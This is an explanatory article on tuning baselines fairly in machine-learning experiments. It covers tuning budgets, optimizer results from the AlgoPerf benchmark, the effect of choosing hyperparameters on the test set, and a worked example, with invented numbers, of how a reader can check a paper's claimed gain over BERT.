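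*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar checklist of 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning. One item is a justification of the baselines, which may be weak if researchers selected them by a different procedure from the new model. Checklists can probably change some habits. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018, and more than 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist the next year. But sharing code is easier than tuning a baseline, and these figures don't show that anyone tuned more carefully.

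### What counts as an equal budget?

An equal budget can mean the same number of trials, the same amount of computing or the same human effort, and these can favour different methods. In Dodge and colleagues' comparison of two sentiment classifiers, training took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for a convolutional network on a graphics processor. Fifty trials therefore took 78 seconds for logistic regression and about 33 minutes for the convolutional network, which is enough time for 1,250 trials of logistic regression.

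Giving each method the same number of trials is reasonable when the methods take similar amounts of computing to train, or when the question is how well each responds to tuning. Giving each the same amount of computing is more useful to someone who wants the best model from a fixed number of processor hours. But that comparison depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so a new method may do badly simply because its code is slow. Researchers can report both the number of trials and the average time per trial, which lets readers make either comparison.

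Human effort is the hardest to measure. Dahl and colleagues describe a researcher who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks and keeps one that seems to work "without much tuning". Trying those methods was itself a search, but it doesn't appear in any count of trials. They suggest testing the finished method on new tasks, where the earlier effort helps only if the method works more generally. The original AlgoPerf rules do this by drawing altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different number of layers, after all entries are final.

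### Methods with extra hyperparameters

A new method often has more hyperparameters than its baseline, so the same number of trials covers its search range less thoroughly. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) measured this on the nine tasks of the current AlgoPerf benchmark. They tried 100 configurations each for Muon, AdEMAMix, NadamW (AdamW with a different form of momentum) and DiLoCo (which adds a second optimizer around AdamW).

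They scored each configuration by dividing the time allowed for a task by the time the configuration took to reach the target, so higher is better. If a run had not reached the target, they estimated the time from its progress. The table shows average scores across the tasks.

| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Configurations scoring 0.20 or less |
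|---|---|---|---|---|
| NadamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon was the best optimizer when it could be tuned on each task, and NadamW was the best when one configuration had to work for every task. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo did best because almost all its configurations worked. DiLoCo failed far less often than NadamW despite having one more hyperparameter, so the number of hyperparameters isn't the only thing that affects failure rates. They also depend on the search ranges.

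To find out which method has the higher best score, researchers should continue both searches until the tuning curves flatten, rather than giving extra trials only to the method with more hyperparameters.

Some extra hyperparameters can also make a new method behave like its baseline. AdEMAMix adds a slower running average to AdamW and gradually increases that average's influence. One AdEMAMix entry came second on the AlgoPerf leaderboard for single configurations, with a score of 0.52. But its developers had set the increase to take 500,000 updates, and the tasks run for only about 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average therefore had almost no influence, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the slow average, scored 0.25 and came 12th out of 13.

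Removing a hyperparameter doesn't always make a method easier to tune. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues tested optimizers that set their own learning rate. With default settings, one of them reached the target on one of the eight tasks, and the others reached none. After a search of 200 configurations per optimizer, the best two reached four or five targets but scored slightly below NadamW. NadamW also had 200 trials, although its search had to include the learning rate.

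### Baselines with years of tuning behind them

A popular baseline like BERT or AdamW benefits from researchers' years of experience with it, which its trial count doesn't include. The tasks may also favour the baseline. Dahl and colleagues point out that Adam naturally works well on models whose designers used Adam to develop them.

But old settings can stop working after a small change to the model. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW and with Nesterov, an older optimizer. They then changed the stride, the distance a filter moves across the image at each step, in the last part of the network.

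| Optimizer | Error, standard stride | Error, changed stride |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| AdamW | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Nesterov with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Nesterov beat AdamW on the standard network. On the altered network, it was far behind until the team added warm-up. A researcher who kept the old Nesterov settings would have concluded that AdamW suits the altered network much better. Published settings should therefore be a candidate in the baseline's search, but should not replace it.

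Developers of new methods may object that they can't match the years of experience people have with tuning the baseline. This objection is fair if the new method loses narrowly, because someone might still find a better hyperparameter range for it. It is less relevant if the new method wins, since any hidden advantage from that experience favored the baseline.

### When a full search is too expensive

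A search of 20 trials takes 20 times the compute of a single training run, and few groups have that much for a large language model. Limited compute is a weaker excuse for skipping the search with models like BERT. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 image and text classifiers in about 8,000 GPU-hours, an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, a search of 30 trials takes less than seven GPU-hours.

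For larger models, researchers can search on small versions and use a formula to predict good settings for the full size. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues note that such formulas usually assume that the kind of data and the basic architecture stay the same. Each method may also need its own formula, as Muon and AdamW did. Researchers can test the prediction with a few full-size runs, for instance at half and double the predicted learning rate.

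Researchers can also agree on tuning rules before anyone knows the results. AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, developers submit a search range or a list of configurations, and the organizers run a fixed number of trials on each task. Under self-tuning, an entry gets no outside search and must set its own hyperparameters or use one configuration for every task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first AlgoPerf competition, reports that the organizers tuned a separate baseline for each set of rules. Five entries beat the external-tuning baseline, but only the winning self-tuning entry could compete with the self-tuning baseline.

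These rules measure something narrower than a full search does. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on eight tasks. Every setting was at least 17% worse on at least one task than the best setting for that task. Self-tuning therefore rewards methods that work reasonably well across all tasks, and a method that would win on each task after tuning can still lose.

Fixed rules don't guarantee that every entry is well tuned either. Two Muon entries in the 2026 results scored 0.28 and 0.42. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues attributed 0.11 of the difference to better hyperparameters and only about 0.03 to faster code and a different software framework. The rules at least make each method's supporters responsible for tuning it, so the developers of a rival method no longer control the baseline.

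### How much does choosing on the test set matter?

Fregonara and colleagues point out that many researchers do something similar to choosing hyperparameters on the test set, which textbooks say never to do. The test labels of ImageNet and GLUE are private, so researchers often choose hyperparameters and report scores on the same public validation data.

To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues used two image datasets (MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10) and three GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA). They tested eight models on each. For every model, they repeated the following experiment 30 times:

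1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the model with 30 random settings.
3. Select one trained model by its validation score and one by its test score.
4. Compare the two on the test set.

That makes 7,200 trained models per dataset. The table shows averages over the eight models, in percentage points. The standard deviation measures how much the test score of the model chosen on validation data varies across the 30 repeats.

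| Dataset | Average gain from choosing on the test set | Average standard deviation between repeats | Neighbouring models that swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 1.1 | 2.2 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | none |
| RTE | 1.8 | 2.3 | none |
| MRPC | 1.3 | 1.3 | one pair |
| CoLA | 0.6 | 0.9 | one pair |

Choosing hyperparameters on the test set instead of validation data gave a statistically significant gain for all 40 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing on the test set can never lower the test score, so significance only required the two methods to make different choices often enough. About three settings were enough for a significant gain on most datasets, but about 13 were needed on CIFAR-10.

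The gain was smaller than the standard deviation in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, with all four exceptions on MRPC, and in 15 of 16 cases on RTE and CoLA. A reader who saw only one run could therefore easily mistake the gain for ordinary variation. It would still bias an average over many runs, because it always goes in the same direction.

The gain also didn't carry over to new data. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images, the models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set 86.12%.

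Choosing on the test set for every model raised all the scores by similar amounts, so the rankings barely changed. The two pairs that swapped places were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart to begin with, and the best model stayed the same on all five datasets.

This does not excuse using the test set to choose settings for only one method. On MRPC, BERT scored 82.30 and MobileBERT 82.84 when the team chose settings for both on validation data. If the team had chosen BERT's settings on the test set, BERT would have scored 83.77 and led by 0.93 points instead of trailing by 0.54. The published averages allow the same calculation for every pair of neighbours in the rankings. Using the test set to choose settings for only the lower-ranked model would put it ahead in 14 of 21 pairs on the GLUE tasks, 3 of 7 on MNIST-1D and 1 of 7 on CIFAR-10.

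The study is an even weaker reason to tune one method and leave the other at its defaults. Every model had 30 trials whichever data was used to choose the settings, so the experiment measured the effect of changing that data, not the effect of a larger search.

The small gains may not extend to other kinds of search. Fregonara and colleagues drew all their settings at random, but a person or program that chooses each setting after seeing earlier test results could fit the test set more closely. They tried a larger budget of 100 trials for only one model, on MNIST-1D, and found the same pattern. They did not vary the batch size or test regression problems. They also measured one search at a time, whereas many teams may reuse a popular test set for years.

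### A reader's check

Suppose a paper reports that its new text classifier beats BERT-base on MRPC by 2.5 points. The table lists the details from the paper and its appendix. All the numbers are invented for this example.

| | BERT-base | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| Learning rates tried | 2e-5, 3e-5, 5e-5 | 1e-5 to 1e-3 |
| Best learning rate | 5e-5 | 1.2e-4 |
| Epochs | 3 | 12, chosen from 3 to 20 |
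| Trials | 3 | 40 |
| Final runs | 1 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | not given | 0.6 |

**A reader can check the baseline's settings.** Here the researchers searched BERT's learning rate but fixed its epochs at three, while the new method could train for up to 20. MRPC is small, and Fregonara and colleagues' best runs on it tended to use close to ten epochs, so BERT may have stopped too early. The settings alone don't prove this, because three epochs may have been enough in this setup. If a paper gives no settings for the baseline, a reader can't tell whether anyone tuned it.

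**A reader can look up other scores for the same model and test split.** If a new method scores 86.6 and three other papers report 84.9, 85.8 and 86.3 for BERT-base, the method leads the middle score by 0.8 points and the highest by 0.3. Survey tables and Ritzert's graph-learning leaderboard can help readers find such scores.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if the model version, data split and measure all match. Fregonara and colleagues' 82.3 for BERT-base on MRPC doesn't show that 84.1 is a good score, because they made their own splits and trained on fewer distinct examples. Higher scores elsewhere show that BERT can do better, but the gap could come from preprocessing or a programming error instead of tuning. Papers that report similar scores may all have copied the same poor settings, so their agreement doesn't prove good tuning.

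**A best value at the edge of the grid may mean the search was too narrow.** BERT's best learning rate, 5e-5, is the highest of the three tried, so a higher one might work better. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the learning rate made no difference, the best of three values would still be at one end of the grid two times out of three. Steadily rising validation scores, say from 83.0 to 83.9 to 84.8, would be stronger evidence, but they wouldn't show how much a higher rate would add. Fregonara and colleagues' results suggest that it might not add much, because their best rates were mostly between 3e-5 and 5e-5.

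**A reader can compare the number of trials.** The new method had 40 and BERT had three. If the two methods were equally good and their validation scores had a standard deviation of 1 point across trials, the extra trials would give the new method an average validation lead of 1.3 points, and perhaps half of that would remain on the test set. The extra trials could therefore explain a substantial part of the reported margin, but the counts alone don't show that they did.

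**Set the margin against seed variation.** The paper gives no standard deviation for BERT, so the reader has to borrow one. Fregonara and colleagues found 1.37 points for BERT-base on MRPC. That is probably too high here, because they also changed the data split and the search in every repeat. With one run of BERT and five of the new method, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.37²/1 + 0.6²/5) = 1.40.

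The reported margin of 2.5 points is 1.8 standard errors, so chance is a possible explanation. The 0.8-point lead over the middle score from other papers is smaller than the standard error. Five runs of BERT as well would reduce the standard error to 0.67 and make the 2.5-point margin much harder to attribute to chance, but they would not show whether the tuning was adequate.

The reader can reasonably conclude that the paper has not shown that its method beats a well-tuned BERT, though the method may still be better. To find out, someone could give BERT 40 trials with up to 20 epochs and a wider range of learning rates, then run the best setting with five new seeds. At an hour or less per run, the test should take less than two days.
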